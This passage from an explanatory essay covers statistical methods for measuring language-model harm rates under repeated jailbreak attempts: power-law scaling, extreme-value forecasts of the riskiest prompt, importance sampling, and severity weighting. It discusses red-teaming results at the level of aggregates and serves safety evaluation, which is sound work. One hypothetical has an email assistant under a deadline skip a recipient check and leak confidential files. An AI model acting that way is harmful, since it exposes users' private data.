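1. A prompt with harm rate p stays safe through k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. This falls exponentially as k grows.
2. The average over prompts is the mean of (1 − p)^k, weighted by how common each value of p is.
3. After many attempts, almost the only prompts still safe are those with tiny harm rates, for which (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp).
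4. If the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), for some positive number b, then adding up these exponentials gives an average proportional to k^(−b), which is a power law.

They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average implies this pattern of harm rates near zero. (They work with the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost equal to the remaining gap once success is common.)

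If harm rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that b = 1, the average share of prompts still safe after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). This is about 1% after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000. Over that tenfold drop in the average, the probability that a prompt with a 1% harm rate stays safe falls more than 8,000-fold, from 37% to 0.004%. The average declines more slowly because the prompts still safe after more attempts are mostly those with lower harm rates.

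Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on data from the earlier studies, which covered the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and several commercial and open-weight models on 159 harmful prompts. Performance on individual problems and prompts followed the exponential pattern, and the single-attempt success rates were generally concentrated near zero, as the explanation requires. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average rose faster than a power law. It gave a harmful response to every prompt within the available attempts, so no group of highly resistant prompts slowed the rise. The evidence supports the explanation, though Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that power laws may appear partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty.

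An evaluator can't infer an individual prompt's risk from the average curve, and the curve also changes how a risk factor's effect appears. A factor that adds 2 to the log-odds multiplies very small harm rates by about 7.4, which is like giving every user 7.4 times as many attempts. If the share of prompts still safe after repeated attempts follows a power law with b = 0.4, the factor divides that share by 7.4^0.4, or about 2.2. If 40% of prompts were still safe without the factor, about 18% would be safe with it, an average effect of 22 points, though no single prompt need have an effect near that size.

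*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure for prediction. It fits a beta distribution to the harm rates from up to 100 attempts per prompt and extends the resulting curve to 1,000 attempts. Suppose 60% of prompts have produced a harmful response after 100 attempts and the fitted exponent is 0.3. Ten times as many attempts would divide the remaining 40% by 10^0.3, or about 2, leaving 20%, so the forecast is 80%. The paper's forecasts were much more accurate than those of a simple baseline, but they assume independent attempts and apply only to the set of prompts, attack method and judge used in the fit.

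They also found that the ranking of two attack methods can reverse as the number of attempts increases. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method succeeded less often than the other on a single attempt but more often by 15 attempts. If an evaluator treats the choice of method as a risk factor, even the direction of its effect depends on the number of attempts.

### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

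A deployed model may receive a million times as many prompts as an evaluator can test, so its riskiest prompt will probably be worse than any in the test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict how much worse. It first estimates the harm rate of each test prompt, which can be above zero even if a single response was harmless. It then examines how the highest harm rates grow as the number of prompts increases.

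Jones and colleagues convert each harm rate p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts with scores at least that high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the points should lie near a straight line under fairly general conditions. They fit that line and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the riskiest 1% have harm rates of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% have rates of at least 1%. Between these two thresholds, the negative natural logarithm of the harm rate falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight-line trend continues, this value falls by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast harm rate for the worst prompt is 4.6% among 10,000 prompts and 13% among 100,000.

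The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts at the top. If the 1% in this example had been 0.5%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 4%, and if it had been 2%, the forecast would be 29%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To limit computation, the main test measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful response.

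The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Underestimating the risk gives false reassurance, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

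Most of the probabilities in that test were tiny, so errors of this size were under 2 percentage points on average. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, or 17 percentage points.

With these errors, an evaluator who forecasts the worst prompt once with goal conflict and once without it could struggle to detect a true sevenfold difference, because each forecast could be wrong by a factor of 50. Using the same prompts in both conditions might cancel part of the error. Jones and colleagues did not test this comparison. They also did not test forecasts where later prompts come from a different source than the test prompts, though they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

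Follow-up work has reduced the computation needed for the first step. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful response, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of a fixed sentence. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful responses more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by how much more or less likely it is under the original model. With 500 samples, this method can estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

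Angell and colleagues also forecast the highest harm rate among a new set of prompts. If a share F of test prompts have harm rates at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F at 99.9%, the chance is 63% for 1,000 new prompts. To test the forecasts, they randomly split one collection of reworded requests and used 30% to forecast the other 70%. The forecasts matched the results closely, but the test was easy because the new set came from the same source and was only about twice as large as the first.

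### Severity

A harm rate counts a misfiled email and a leaked medical record equally. Suppose an evaluator tests how a tight deadline affects an email assistant, and that a misfiled email does 1 unit of harm and a leaked confidential file does 100. Under the deadline, the assistant skips optional steps and misfiles fewer emails, but it also skips a check on recipients and sends more confidential files to the wrong person.

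| | Without deadline | With deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Misfiled messages | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Leaked files | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Harm rate | 10.1% | 4.5% |
| Expected harm per 1,000 responses | 200 units | 540 units |

The deadline lowers the harm rate by 5.6 percentage points but makes expected harm 2.7 times as large. If a leak were less than 15 times as bad as a misfiled message, the deadline would reduce expected harm instead. Readers may disagree about how much worse a leak is, so the evaluator should publish the rates of leaks and misfiled messages separately and let readers apply their own weights.

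Severe outcomes are usually rarer than mild ones, so changes in them are harder to detect. An evaluator would need about 280 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in misfiled messages, but about 3,000 for the same chance of detecting the rise in leaks. With 500 runs per condition, the evaluator would probably detect the fall in misfiled messages, miss the rise in leaks, and wrongly conclude that the deadline makes the assistant safer.

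Many evaluations deal with severity by counting every response at or above a cutoff score as harmful, and the choice of cutoff can change the results a lot. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares ways of judging the same responses from two Llama models under attack. One judge scores responses from 1 to 5. Counting its scores of 3 and above gives a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gives 1.3%. Another judge's rate barely changes with the cutoff because its scores cluster at the two ends of its scale. A risk factor that mainly turned 3s into 5s would have little effect on the first judge's rate with a cutoff of 3, but a large effect with a cutoff of 5.

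Evaluators can also score severity directly. Kempermann and colleagues, in their study of advice to vulnerable users, had the judge separately rate the likelihood and severity of harm to the user, each from 1 to 7. Separate ratings distinguish a minor harm that is likely from a severe one that is unlikely. But multiplying the two ratings would not give expected harm, because a harm rated 6 for likelihood isn't twice as probable as one rated 3, and the worst outcomes may be thousands of times as bad as the mildest.

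### Worst-case figures and ordinary users

The worst result that testers find depends on how hard they look, so reporting only that result can mislead, even when the main concern is catastrophe. In the forecasting example above, testing the same model on 1,000 prompts would give a worst harm rate of about 1%, while testing it on 100,000 would give about 13%. A comparison of worst cases with and without a risk factor is therefore fair only if testers put the same effort into both. The report should give the number of prompts, the number of attempts at each and the search method.

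Searching harder can also make the worst case found less relevant to ordinary use. Jones and colleagues point out that optimising prompts can uncover behaviour too rare to arise in practice, and can still miss real dangers if the search covers the wrong kinds of input. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, that automated attack searches show how a model fails but not how probable those failures are.

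Their alternative is to estimate the probability that a response exceeds a chosen level of severity, given a stated distribution of prompts. The method approaches the extreme level in steps. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on, then one in 10,000 passes the fourth. At each step the method generates new prompts similar to those that passed, so it needs far fewer runs than random sampling. Eshra and colleagues applied it to excessively long and repetitive output, not to dangerous advice. They also assembled their prompts from tokens using a mathematical rule, and they caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

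Deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues tested on real conversations, estimates rates of harmful responses for ordinary users but can't measure the rates of very rare events. An evaluator who saw no harm in 100,000 simulated responses could rule out only harm rates above about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service with a billion responses a day would produce 30,000 harmful ones daily.

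The weight given to persistent users should depend on how many there are and how much damage each can do. Suppose a million people send ordinary prompts from the 90/10 example, and 1,000 of them each try 100 times while the rest try once. Goal conflict would cause about 15,500 more people in the larger group, and about 620 more in the smaller one, to get at least one harmful response. A persistent user is 40 times as likely to be affected, but persistent users make up only 4% of the extra people affected. They would account for most of the extra harm only if each success by a persistent user did more than 25 times as much damage as a harmful response to anyone else. That may well be true of someone seeking help with a weapon, but it is unlikely for someone who wants an email rewritten.
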